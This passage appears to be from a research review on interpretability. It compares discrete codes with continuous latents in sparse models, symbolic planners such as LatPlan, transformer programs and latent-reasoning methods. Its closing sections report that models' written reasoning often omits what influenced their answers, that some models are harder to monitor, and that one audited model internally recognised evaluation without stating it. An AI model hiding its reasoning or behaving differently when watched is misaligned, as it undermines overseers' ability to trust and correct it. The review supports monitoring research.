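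The TopK models performed much worse than ordinary models, although the paper describes the gap as a few points. On ARC-Easy, a set of mostly four-choice science questions, the largest ordinary model got 64.1% right and the largest TopK model got 32.6%, not far above guessing. The 24-layer TopK model also predicted held-out text slightly worse than an ordinary model of the same width with eight layers. Continuous strengths clearly don't prevent a sparse model from losing a lot of performance. This loss can't be compared directly with that of Codebook Features, because Takahashi and colleagues trained their models from scratch and restricted the residual stream itself.

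### The neurons that were already there

Tamkin and colleagues motivated their method by arguing that continuous vectors mix many pieces of information and that no feature in them is ever truly off. Several findings from 2026 suggest that ordinary neurons are more promising than this implies. Arora and colleagues' experiments are the most relevant because they tested neurons by intervention and compared them with sparse autoencoders.

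They looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on the choice of verb, kept the top ones and set the others to their average values. With $m$ as the model's preference for the correct verb, faithfulness is the share of this preference that survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{kept neurons}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{none})}$$

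Faithfulness is 0.9 if the whole model scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one, and that gap falls to 3.6 with only the kept neurons and to 0 with every neuron averaged out. About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness. Averaging out those neurons and keeping all the others removed nearly all of the gap.

Much of the improvement over earlier work came from changing which values were treated as neurons. An MLP block computes a long list of activations, applying a nonlinear function to each one, and then mixes them into a shorter output. Earlier studies had often used the entries of this output as their neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations before mixing and needed about 100 times fewer neurons. A better way of estimating influence closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders.

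This matters for the comparison with neurons in *Codebook Features*. Tamkin and colleagues counted 128 neurons in each MLP layer, which equals the width of their model's embeddings, so these may have been entries of the mixed output. If so, the 70.5% precision of the best neurons understates the precision achievable with the original network.

Arora and colleagues also steered neurons. For a question asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 influential neurons and selected 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, rescaling one neuron switched the answer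 from the capital to the state.

The researchers had to choose a strength for these edits, between −4 and 4, and they picked the 23 neurons by hand. According to the paper, a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. But the model was an ordinary one with 8 billion parameters, about twenty times the size of the largest codebook model, and it lost no performance.

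Cammarata's October essay and Shone and Dunlap's November study, both described earlier, weaken the case for accepting a slower and less accurate model in order to get a codebook. If most neurons have one main job, or contribute one concept at a time, there is less mixing for a codebook to undo. Neither finding shows that neurons are easier to read than codes.

Codes might still have an advantage in editing facts, since Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong. Tamkin and colleagues steered topics but not facts, and even in their artificial language they had to swap codes in several layers to be effective.

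## Planning and rule-based reasoning over learned symbols

Van den Oord and colleagues suggested in 2017 that discrete codes would suit planning, but didn't test the idea. Other researchers tested it by connecting neural networks to classical planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. These planners take facts written by a person as input, such as "panel 7 is in the top left corner", so a network that replaces the person has to produce output in the same form.

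### What a planner does with a state

In STRIPS, a planning formalism from 1971, a state is the set of facts that are currently true. Each action $a$ has four lists: the facts that must be true before it (POS), the facts that must be false (NEG), the facts it makes true (ADD) and the facts it makes false (DEL). If the state $s$ meets the first two conditions, the action produces the new state

$$s' = (s \setminus \text{DEL}(a)) \cup \text{ADD}(a)$$

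Suppose a state has two bits and an action changes (0, 1) to (1, 0). The rule for this action requires the first bit to be off and the second to be on, then turns the first on and the second off.

The planner also keeps a list of the states it has visited and checks each new state against it to avoid exploring any state twice. With bits, the comparison is exact. A continuous latent might be 0.80 for one photograph of a scene and 0.81 for the next, so an exact comparison would treat them as different states. Allowing a tolerance helps, but if 0.80 counts as equal to 0.84, and 0.84 as equal to 0.88, a chain of such matches can join states that are clearly different.

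Rounding a continuous autoencoder's latent values after training isn't enough if they must be decoded back into images. Asai and Fukunaga (2017) point out in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* that the decoder never learned to draw images from zeros and ones.

### From pictures to a plan

Asai and Fukunaga built LatPlan, a system that writes the planner's input from pictures alone. It works in five steps:

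1. An autoencoder learns to turn images into bits and back, using the Gumbel-softmax method.
2. The encoder converts pairs of images, taken before and after unnamed actions, into pairs of bit strings, from which LatPlan derives action rules.
3. A user supplies one picture of the starting state and one of the goal, and the encoder converts both.
4. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that connects them.
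5. The decoder draws every state along the way.

LatPlan assumes only that actions have fixed outcomes and that each picture shows everything relevant. Nothing built into it specifies that the pictures show tiles or that tiles slide. The 2017 version handled the 8-puzzle (a 3 × 3 sliding puzzle), the Towers of Hanoi and LightsOut, in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours.

Deriving the rules was the hardest step. The simplest version of LatPlan wrote one rule for each pair of images, so it needed to see every possible move. Another version generalised from a sample of moves, but its rules stayed inside a neural network, where standard planners couldn't use them. In a longer paper also called *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021) designed a network whose learned effects convert directly into STRIPS. Their final version also learns preconditions,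 by predicting the state before an action from the state after it.

LatPlan was tested on the 8-puzzle, the 15-puzzle, Blocksworld (stacking blocks), Sokoban (pushing boxes) and two versions of LightsOut. In one example, the standard planner Fast Downward used the learned rules to find an optimal 14-step solution to a 15-puzzle made from pictures.

### One scene with many codes

The 15-puzzle has about 10 trillion reachable arrangements, so 44 bits are enough to number them. LatPlan usually has more bits than it needs, because finding the most compact code is difficult. An example rule file from Asai and colleagues lists 200 propositions. The surplus bits caused a failure that Asai and Kajino (2019) named the symbol stability problem in *Towards Stable Symbol Grounding with Zero-Suppressed State AutoEncoder*. A bit that the decoder ignores can flip at random, even when the encoder receives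 the same image twice. Slight noise in the image can also flip a bit whose probability is close to 50%.

If ten bits can flip freely, the same scene can have 1,024 codes. The planner then treats a state it has already visited as new, which slows the search. It may also fail to find a plan that exists, because an action can lead to one code for a scene while the next action's rule applies only to a different code for that scene. The original LatPlan worked around this by encoding the same image several times.

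The standard training objective encourages the flipping. It penalises each bit for departing from a prior probability $p$ of being on. If the encoder switches the bit on with probability $q$, the penalty is

$$q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

With the usual $p = 0.5$, the penalty is zero when the bit is equally likely to be on or off and 0.69 when it is always on or always off. If a bit helps the decoder, the benefit outweighs this penalty, but an unused bit has the lowest penalty when it is random. Asai and Kajino found that LatPlan's published code departed from the standard objective in a way that accidentally discouraged randomness, and they concluded that this was essential to the original results.

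If $p$ were lowered to 0.1, an unused bit would add the least loss when it is usually off. Asai and Kajino added a term with the same aim, which pushes unused bits towards zero. They compare it to the planner's convention that any fact not listed is false. The new version used fewer active bits, had more stable codes and solved more planning problems. It was also less sensitive to the number of bits the researchers chose.

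Synonyms, such as the several speech codes for one phoneme, are a much bigger problem for a planner than for a person, who could keep a list of them. A planner identifies a state only by its exact code.

### Whether a person can read LatPlan's bits

LatPlan shows that a planner can use learned codes that a person may be unable to read. One of its rules begins by requiring bit 16 to be off and bit 36 to be on, and its effects include switching bit 60 on and bit 87 off. Asai and colleagues call it an issue that a human observer can't interpret the sequence of states. The network learned each bit's role without supervision, so a bit needn't match anything a person would name. The learned actions needn't match familiar moves either.

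People can check that a plan looks legal by reading the decoded pictures instead of the bits, but they can't tell from the pictures why an action's rule requires bit 36. A continuous autoencoder's latents can also be decoded into pictures, so this kind of legibility comes from the decoder. Someone could flip bit 36 and decode the result, but if several bits together represent a tile's position, the altered code may not correspond to any real arrangement.

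Even so, planning favours separating factors in a way that reconstruction alone doesn't. If the coloured shapes from earlier have separate codes for colour and shape, an action that paints any object red needs only one rule, which sets the colour to 0. In the scrambled version, where the second code mixes colour and shape, painting a blue square changes (2, 3) to (0, 1), while painting a blue star changes (2, 1) to (0, 3). A STRIPS rule can't calculate the second value, so the planner needs 12 rules, one for each object that isn't already red. A search for the shortest set of rules should therefore favour the separate codes.

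### Letting actions decide what the bits mean

Ajith and Chamzas (2026) use this preference for short rules in *STRIPS-WM*. Their system learns from images taken before and after a robot's actions. Unlike LatPlan, it also receives a number identifying each action, but no description of what the action does. A network with finite scalar quantisation learns to predict the next image's code from the current code and the action, without reconstructing images. The distinct codes become the nodes of a graph, and the observed actions its edges.

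A constraint solver then assigns yes-or-no predicates to every node and produces one STRIPS rule per action. It searches first for rules that reproduce the observed transitions, then for rules that exclude actions unobserved at a given node. Among equally good solutions, it chooses the one with the fewest effects, then the fewest preconditions. Finally, a classifier learns to recognise the predicates in new images.

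Ajith and Chamzas tested the system on stacking blocks and on arranging five objects in seven places on a dinner table:

| Task | True states | Graph nodes | States after the solver | Predicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 16 | 16 | 16 | 9 |
| Dinner table, simulated | 101 | 101 | 101 | 35 |
| Dinner table, real images | 71 | 111 | 71 | 35 |

With real images, the network gave some arrangements more than one code, much as LatPlan did. The solver corrected this by assigning the same predicates to duplicate nodes, which reduced 111 nodes to 71 states. Searching the graph directly solved 93.5% of the real-image problems, and searching with the learned rules solved all of them.

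The system also solved every block-stacking problem. On the simulated dinner table, it succeeded less often on longer plans, even though the rules reproduced every observed transition. A version of LatPlan given the same action numbers did worse. The solver improved planning even when Ajith and Chamzas gave it the graph LatPlan had learned, so part of the gain comes from how the system finds its rules.

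The 35 predicates may well be readable, since five objects in seven places give 35 possible facts of the form "the cup is in place 3", and three stacks of up to three blocks have nine positions. But the numbers may match only because Ajith and Chamzas chose them with such facts in mind. Their tests measure the number of states and the success of plans, not what a predicate means.

The system also couldn't recover when a simulated robot arm dropped an object between two places, because the arrangement matched none of the 101 states. The classifier had been 99.7% accurate on arrangements within the list, even with disturbances. A finite list of states is easy to search, but it doesn't cover situations missing from the training data.

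Bizzaro and Serafini (2026) shape the bits more directly in *Discrete World Models via Regularization*. They also drop reconstruction, so the model could give every image the same code, which is easy to predict. They add penalties for bits that rarely change, correlated pairs of bits, and groups of three bits that depend on one another. The three-bit penalty detects codes in which one bit is on exactly when two others differ, which the pairwise penalty would miss.

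Independence alone can't separate colour from shape, as the scrambled codes showed. Another penalty might help, because it encourages each action to change only a few bits, for example between one and six. Bizzaro and Serafini tested these choices on an 8-puzzle made of handwritten digits, with 64 bits per image. They trained a linear readout to recover the digit in each cell:

| Version | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, noisy images |
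|---|---|---|
| All penalties | 93% | 95% |
| Without the penalty on constant bits | 12% | 11% |
| Without the penalty on correlated pairs | 42% | 39% |
| Without the penalty on groups of three | 56% | 67% |
| Without the penalty on changing many bits | 89% | 38% |

The full method also beat the autoencoders it was compared with. Bizzaro and Serafini trained the readout on the true arrangements, so its accuracy shows that the bits contain the arrangement in a simple form, but not that any single bit has an identifiable meaning. A neural network still predicts how the bits change, so there are no written rules to inspect. Bizzaro and Serafini leave planning and the readability of the learned transitions to future work.

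### Codes that suit a controller or a solver

A robot's planner can also fail by choosing a state that the robot can't reach. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed the codes in their *Vector-Quantized World Model* around this problem. Ordinary vector quantisation goes by straight-line distance, but a gripper that is holding a disc and one that is just touching it may have very similar latents, although getting from one to the other takes several movements. Xu and colleagues instead choose the code that the robot's controller can reach in the fewest steps:

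$$\phi(z) = \arg\min_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} d(z, q)$$

Here $\mathcal{Q}$ is the codebook and $d(z, q)$ is the number of actions the controller takes before it first gets close to $q$. The researchers estimate this by running the controller inside a learned continuous world model. To build the codebook, they repeatedly add the recorded state that the controller can reach from the most states not yet covered.

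The planner searches over these codes, and the continuous controller moves the robot from one to the next, using camera images to correct errors. On a physical Tower of Hanoi, the system made 100% task progress after training only on short clips of play, at least 95 percentage points more than the competing industrial models. It could plan about five minutes of movement in under a second.

This is strong evidence that discrete codes help with long plans, but the codes work with a continuous controller, a continuous world model and continuous latents from V-JEPA 2. The codes have no names, but each one is the latent of a recorded image, so a person could look up that image, much as they could choose from saved examples of CLAW's continuous actions. The image wouldn't show which other states share the code, because that depends on what the controller can do.

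In *What Makes a Good Symbol for Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Planning?*, Pan, Liu and Mao (2026) call a symbol good if fixing its value makes the rest of the problem easier to solve without losing the best solution. In one group of tasks, yes-or-no variables record which parts of a robot are touching an object, and continuous variables record positions and forces. Once all the contact variables are fixed, a computer can solve the rest quickly, but each additional contact variable doubles the number of combinations. Their algorithm looks for a few sums and differences of the contact variables that, once fixed, are enough to make the rest easy to solve.

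On six tasks, these symbols made each planning step 1.34 to 4.81 times as fast as solving the whole problem directly, with success rates from 88% to 100%. Four earlier ways of inventing symbols were all slower than using no symbols. One of them, pix2pred, gets its predicates from a vision-language model and took roughly 11 to 100 times as long as the direct method. It produced symbols such as "rotation_error_small", which shows that a symbol anyone can read can still be a poor one for a solver.

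Pan and colleagues examined 127 hand-defined yes-or-no factors for a block-pushing task. The factors that their symbols determined most often were more likely to have a clear human meaning and mattered more for success. In another task, one of their invented symbols corresponds to the index finger touching the object. But people had already defined the contact variables, so symbols built from them have readable parts.

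Pan and colleagues also divided the choices of a continuous neural policy, which had no predefined variables, into symbols. In an obstacle-avoidance task, these symbols reduced the number of searches needed to reliably find a near-optimal action from 7.03 to 2.00. Clustering the policy's actions raised the number to 16.25, so visibly distinct groups of behaviour weren't necessarily useful to the solver.

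A vision-language model then labelled videos from the different regions, for example as "pushing from outside". Fixing a symbol made the robot pass an obstacle on the chosen side in 94% or 100% of successful runs, depending on the side. In a task that required aligning an object, the figures were 75% and 81%. These edits to behaviour are useful, but the symbols were named only after they had been learned, and the underlying policy stayed continuous.

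### Replacing the rules after training

*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that starts from concepts supplied by people. One of the paper's two games has two rooms separated by a door. The agent has to step on a button to open the door, avoid lava and reach a goal. The model uses six concepts to record whether each of the 135 cells contains the agent, the goal, a wall, lava, the button or the door. People also supplied a complete set of rules. Under one rule, an agent moving right will be in the next cell unless a wall blocks it.

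Only the encoder learns. For each recorded game, it receives the images, the actions and three facts: whether the agent ever reached the goal, whether it stepped on lava and whether the door opened. The encoder has to fill in the concepts so that they agree with these facts and with the rules.

An encoder can satisfy the rules without learning the correct concepts. Under one rule, if the agent tries to move right but stays where it is, there must be a wall. The encoder can satisfy this rule by never detecting an agent. Andreoni and colleagues prevented this during training. Without that safeguard, the F1 score for recognising concepts fell from 1.00 to 0.25.

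Andreoni and colleagues tested editing by changing how the door worked. In training, the door stayed open after the agent pressed the button. In the test, the door opened and closed at every step and crushed the agent if it was in the doorway when the door closed. They replaced the transition rules and left the encoder unchanged. The model solved 94.9% of the new problems, compared with 96.3% under the original rules. This is the most direct success at editing among these systems, because a person wrote down the intended change and the plans followed it.

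LeWM, a purely neural world model, solved only 7.2% of the changed problems. Nobody could give LeWM the new rules, and it hadn't seen the new door in training, so the gap mostly shows the value of having rules to replace. Andreoni and colleagues also say that users can change the goal by writing a new formula, but in the reported tests the goal was always to reach the goal cell.

Little of this success depends on discrete values. The model's structure is symbolic, but it stores each fact as a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and combines these degrees with arithmetic. If one fact has a value of 0.9 and another 0.8, the rule used for training multiplies them, so "both are true" has a value of 0.72. The model plans by gradually adjusting its actions to make "the agent eventually reaches the goal" as true as possible, so it doesn't need a classical planner.

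Andreoni and colleagues also compared it with NeSy-MM, which received the same concepts, rules and labels but reasons over states in which every fact is either true or false. For LeWM, they trained a linear readout with the correct labels. These are the F1 scores for locating the agent and the door:

| Model | From an image | After 40 imagined steps |
|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and colleagues, degrees of truth | 1.00 | 1.00 |
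| NeSy-MM, true-or-false states | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| LeWM, continuous latent with a readout | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The readout recovered the concepts from LeWM's continuous latent perfectly at first. Its errors built up later because LeWM had to learn the game's dynamics, whereas the other two models received them. NeSy-MM had exact rules but often started from the wrong state. The two rule-based models use different training methods, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of using degrees rather than strict values. Still, named concepts and correct rules clearly helped with editing, and strictly discrete states weren't necessary.

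The conditions were favourable because the games were small grids with fixed outcomes, every relevant object was visible, people knew all the rules, and the encoder examined each cell separately. Where nobody can write complete rules, a wrong concept might go unnoticed because fewer rules would contradict it.

### Turning a transformer into a program

In the systems above, rules operate on the output of a perception network. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) instead trained a small transformer under constraints that allow a program to convert the resulting network itself into rules, written as Python code.

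Each part of the model reads particular named variables and writes its result to its own new variable, so results don't overlap as they do in an ordinary residual stream. Most variables take one value from a finite set. An attention head learns a table that pairs each value at the current position with one value to look for elsewhere. With an alphabet of eight letters, the table has eight lines, such as "if this letter is a, find a position containing c". Training uses the Gumbel-softmax method to select variables and table entries, which are fixed afterwards.

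The programs exceeded 99% accuracy on five of seven algorithmic tasks, including reversing and sorting short sequences. Friedman and colleagues also trained programs to classify text and find names in it, and these did about as well as small standard transformers. Accuracy dropped on some of the algorithmic tasks when the sequences and alphabets grew, and the discrete choices made larger models harder to train.

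Because the code is the model, a person can run it in an ordinary debugger and trace an error to a particular line. Unlike LatPlan's pictures, the code meets the requirement that a description include everything the network uses. Some lines can still be hard to understand. A sorting program can contain many attention tables whose purpose is clear only in combination, and for English text the model learns its own word categories, which a reader has to interpret from the words in them. Friedman and colleagues support their claim that the programs are easy to interpret with worked examples, which give little indication of how well a person could follow a much larger program.

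## Reasoning in discrete tokens and reasoning in continuous vectors

When a language model works through a problem before answering, it usually writes the steps in words, a practice called chain of thought. People can read these steps, but a single answer may take thousands of tokens. Researchers have therefore tried to replace the words with shorter sequences of either continuous vectors or learned discrete tokens that aren't words. All three kinds of reasoning can be tested on the same problems, which allows a fairly direct comparison of discrete and continuous latents.

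### Words, vectors and codes

At each step $t$, a language model's last layer outputs a vector $h_t$. In ordinary text generation, the model turns this vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token $w_t$, and takes that token's embedding $E(w_t)$ as its next input. Continuous methods skip the choice of a token. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes them as feeding back the vector itself, after an optional transformation $g$:

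$$\text{words: } e_{t+1} = E(w_t) \qquad\qquad \text{vectors: } e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

Coconut, the best-known continuous method, leaves the vector unchanged, while a method called CODI first passes it through a small trained network. Both learn from written solutions, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) explain in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* Coconut starts with a model that writes out its steps, and training replaces those steps with vectors one at a time until no written steps remain. CODI trains a written and a continuous version together and pushes them towards the same internal state at one key token. Nothing in this training specifies what any particular vector should represent, as *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) also notes.

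Picking a token is a kind of quantisation. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits, whereas the vector used to pick it has hundreds or thousands of entries. But this limit applies only to the next input, because later steps can use attention to read activations from earlier positions, including those for the question. A model can therefore write discrete steps and still get its answer some other way.

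### Turning written solutions into codes

*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposed Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR), in which the model writes a few codes before its answer. To produce the codes, Chang and colleagues draw a written solution as a square image and pass it to DeepSeek-OCR2, a system for reading documents. Its encoder turns an image with sides of $L$ pixels into $(L/64)^2$ vectors, so a 128-pixel image gives four vectors and the largest image, at 1,024 pixels, gives 256. Those 256 vectors can represent up to 2,048 text tokens.

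Vector quantisation then replaces each vector with the nearest of 10,000 codes. Training adds random noise before the choice, so that more of the codebook gets used. A decoder learns to recover the solution's text from the codes alone. Chang and colleagues trained this part of the system on about a million solutions, then taught a language model to use the codes in three stages:

1. **Alignment.** The language model stays frozen while new input and output layers learn to connect the codes to it. The training examples are sequences of codes followed by the text they came from.
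2. **Fine-tuning.** The whole model learns to produce codes and then an answer when given a question.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model generates its own codes and earns a reward for a correct answer, plus smaller rewards for the right format and for codes that decode into a useful solution.

A decoded solution counts as useful if a frozen language model, given the question and the solution, answers correctly. This is a sensible way to keep the codes readable, but the frozen model may solve an easy problem without help from the decoded text, so meaningless codes can earn the reward too.

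### Fewer tokens, lower accuracy

Chang and colleagues tested DLR on four sets of arithmetic word problems. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, later tested a new continuous method on the same sets. These are the results with Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters:

| Method | Form of the steps | GSM8K | Average of four sets | Tokens or vectors used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | words | 83.1% | 79.2% | 105.1 |
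| Direct answer | none | 27.4% | 48.1% | 0 |
| Coconut | continuous | 16.9% | 31.6% | 6 |
| CoLaR | continuous | 40.0% | 47.3% | 31.8 |
| DLR, before reinforcement learning | discrete | 47.4% | 56.9% | 5.3 |
| DLR, complete | discrete | 62.2% | 62.9% | 5.4 |
| CALR | continuous | 62.3% | 63.7% | 32 |

DLR uses about a twentieth as many tokens as written reasoning, but its average accuracy is 16 points lower. The gap is largest on GSM-Hard, which repeats the GSM8K problems with much bigger numbers. DLR got 19.3% of these right, compared with 52.3% for written reasoning. The codes' limited capacity probably isn't the main reason for the gap, since CALR's 32 continuous vectors did no better, at 17.6%.

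The 16-point lead over CoLaR is less impressive than it looks, because a model that answers directly, with no reasoning steps, also beats CoLaR slightly. Other continuous baselines may be too weak as well. On the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, Chang and colleagues list CODI at 13.3% on GSM8K and DLR at 43.4%. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained CODI on the instruction-tuned version of the same model, it got 56.0%, close to the 55.6% its developers had published. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained on solutions written as short equations, while Chang and colleagues used full sentences, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the gap of more than 40 points between the two CODI results makes it hard to conclude that reasoning in discrete tokens works better than reasoning in continuous vectors. CALR's result also weakens the case for discrete tokens, since it matched DLR without any reinforcement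 learning, though it used about six times as many steps.

### What the decoded codes leave out

Chang and colleagues argue that DLR is interpretable because the decoder can translate its codes back into text. They support this with six examples. In one, Eliza earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and $12 an hour for five hours of overtime. In the decoded text, her name is Ethan and the phrase "extra comic pays" appears, but the calculations are right (40 × 10 = 400, 5 × 12 = 60 and 400 + 60). The decoder receives only the codes, not the question, so these numbers almost certainly came from the codes.

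In other examples, metres become miles and slices of pizza become people at a party. Chang and colleagues consider such changes trivial, which is fair if a reader only wants the arithmetic. But a reader who doesn't know the question can't tell which details are wrong. The decoder has learned to write solutions to word problems, so it can fill gaps in the codes with plausible story details, and it could do the same with reasoning steps.

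In a fourth example, the arithmetic is wrong as well. A lemon tree costs $90 to plant and produces 2,256,855 lemons a year, which sell for $1.50 each, so it starts to make money in its first year. The decoded text multiplies the $90 planting cost by the price of a lemon to get $135, and then multiplies by 12. The model still gave the correct answer, 1. Chang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to noise in reconstructing large numbers. If so, the decoder failed to recover the information the model used. Alternatively, the model may not have needed the codes to answer.

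Wei and colleagues measured how often decoding works, using their own reproduction of DLR without the reinforcement-learning stage. They counted a step as recovered only if the decoded text had the right numbers and operation. On average, they recovered 53% of a problem's steps. When they compared the decoded text with the solution to a different problem, the figure was 13%, so the codes contain information about the particular problem. For CALR, the figures were 74% and 7%. The comparison is biased towards CALR, because Wei and colleagues had trained it to produce vectors that this decoder could read.

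### Whether the answer depends on the steps

None of Chang and colleagues' experiments, including those in their appendices, changes a code to see whether the answer changes with it. The closest one stops the model after four codes, which lowered average accuracy by 12.4 points. The complete model therefore seems to depend on its later codes, but the test doesn't show that it depends on what they represent. A model trained to finish its codes before answering might do worse after any interruption.

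Wei and colleagues let each model generate its reasoning steps on 300 GSM8K problems, then replaced or removed those steps before the model answered. They also tested Render-of-Thought, an earlier continuous method that trains a model's vectors to resemble an encoder's output for rendered solutions.

| Change before answering | DLR, discrete | Render-of-Thought, continuous | CALR, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
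| No change | 53% | 43% | 64.3% |
| Steps from another problem | 53% | 42% | 1.4% |
| The same steps for every problem | 53% | 43% | 1.1% |
| Random steps | 52% | 1% | 1.7% |
| Steps removed | 51% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Question removed, steps kept | 1% | 2% | 61.9% |

DLR's answers hardly depended on its codes. Swapping in another problem's codes left 93% of the answers the same, so editing the codes to correct a mistake would usually not have changed the answer. The codes contain readable steps, but the model mostly answers from the question, which is a different failure from the messy edits in image models. Render-of-Thought did need some vectors to be present, but they could come from any problem.

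These results come from a competing group and an incomplete version of DLR. The reproduction scored 44% on the full GSM8K test, while Chang and colleagues reported 48% for the same stage. The early-stopping result gives some reason to think that reinforcement learning might make the complete model rely more on its codes. Removing the codes from that model would be a simple test.

DLR's codes may have helped mainly during training. The reproduction still got 51% of the 300 problems right with the codes removed, while the same base model trained to answer directly got 26.2% on the full test. Learning to predict the codes may have taught the model to do more of the calculation while it processed the question.

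Dilgren and Wiegreffe found something similar in Coconut and CODI. On two sets of logic puzzles, these models almost always gave the same answer when forced to skip their vectors. To separate the effect of training from the effect of the vectors, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer directly, after reasoning in words, or after reasoning in vectors. Coconut's accuracy on the puzzles was the same with and without vectors, and CODI's differed by at most 0.4 points. On arithmetic, however, every model needed at least some of its vectors.

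### Reading and editing continuous steps

When the vectors affect the model's answer, they can be fairly easy to read. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used the model's own output layer to find the ten tokens closest to each vector. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each, so the correct steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In a Coconut model based on GPT-2, the closest tokens to three of the vectors were 30, 40 and 70, in that order.

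They then searched automatically for complete solutions, requiring the numbers in each calculation to appear before its result. The search found a known correct solution for as many as 65% to 93% of the arithmetic problems that the model had answered correctly, depending on the model. Some matches could be coincidences, since the search considers ten tokens for every vector and small numbers are common. A second method reduces this risk and doesn't require a known solution. It proposes a step, changes the numbers in the question and checks whether the tokens change accordingly. The method confirmed a solution for most correct answers but only for a minority of incorrect ones, which are the ones a person would most want to investigate.

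These were small models solving short problems, and their training had used written solutions with similar steps. A larger model could learn a method that doesn't match any written solution. But the results show that continuous reasoning can sometimes be read using the model's existing vocabulary, without a separately trained decoder.

CALR also allows a precise edit. It generates its 32 vectors in four blocks of eight, with each block depending on the earlier ones. Wei and colleagues replaced the second block with the one from another problem whose first step gave a different number, then let the model generate the last two blocks again. Suppose the original problem's first step gives 12, and the remaining steps double that number and add 5, for an answer of 29. If the second block carries the intermediate number, replacing it with the block from a problem whose first step gives 10 should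 change the answer to 25.

In two sets of 120 problems, the model gave the predicted answer 75% and 80% of the time. Wei and colleagues paired problems with the same original answer, so copying the other problem's answer couldn't explain the result. The model usually kept its original answer when the other problem had the same intermediate number but a different answer, and when they replaced the block with an identical copy. The result depended on regenerating the later blocks, since replacing the block without doing so produced the predicted answer only 0.8% of the time. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) includes this regeneration in its definition of an intervention on Coconut and CODI.

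This is stronger evidence for editing than anything reported for DLR, even though the latent is continuous. The edit didn't require choosing a direction or a strength, because the replacement came from a real run. CALR's advantage seems to come from its training, in which a second model, the reader, had to work out the answer from the vectors without receiving the question. The vectors therefore had to contain the information needed for the answer. That requirement isn't specific to continuous vectors, and the same training might make a model depend on discrete codes.

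### Written reasoning can be readable and still mislead

Unlike DLR's codes, words don't need a decoder because people already know what they mean. But a clear explanation may not be faithful, meaning it may not describe the computation that produced the answer. One test is to add a hint to the question and look at the cases where it changes the model's answer. In those cases, a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

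Reasoning models acknowledged such hints only 1% to 20% of the time in experiments that Yanda Chen and colleagues published in 2025, according to the overview in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). The overview also describes a 2026 study by Young, in which the faithfulness of 12 open models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. How a model had been trained predicted its score better than its size did. The two studies use different tests, so their percentages can't be compared directly, but both suggest that explanations often omit what influenced the answer.

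Other experiments covered in the overview change the written steps, much as Wei and colleagues changed DLR's codes. In one, corrupting a step no longer affected the answer after about 70% to 85% of the reasoning. The later steps may still help a reader follow the solution, but the answer is apparently fixed by then. In another 2026 study, reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers lowered the faithfulness of the written steps by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy.

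Models do sometimes rely on their written steps, however. On the logic puzzles where Coconut and CODI barely needed their vectors, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that models reasoning in words needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning to reach a stable answer. Researchers have to test whether an explanation can be trusted for each model and task, and the same is true of DLR's codes.

### Translating activations into words

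Companies are becoming less willing to rely on written reasoning alone. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. One response is to leave the model's continuous activations as they are and translate them into text.

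Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe such a translator in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation $h$ into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone:

$$h \;\longrightarrow\; \text{description} \;\longrightarrow\; \hat h$$

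Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Together they form an autoencoder whose discrete codes are ordinary words. A description that sounds right but leaves out important information makes the reconstruction worse. DLR's decoder is instead trained to reproduce a known solution, so its training doesn't test whether the text accounts for everything in the codes.

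Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee an accurate description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being interpretable or faithful, so the two copies could, in principle, learn to use some words in ways a person wouldn't expect. In practice, the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models tested. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being evaluated, although it hadn't written this down. The researchers checked their case studies with other methods.

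A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, uses one linear calculation per layer to list the concepts represented in an activation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* a preliminary finding that an improved version more reliably finds the intermediate results in a model's reasoning. Both tools work on ordinary language models, so they avoid the loss of accuracy that comes from replacing written reasoning with codes. But they lack a bottleneck, so the model may use information that the translation leaves out.

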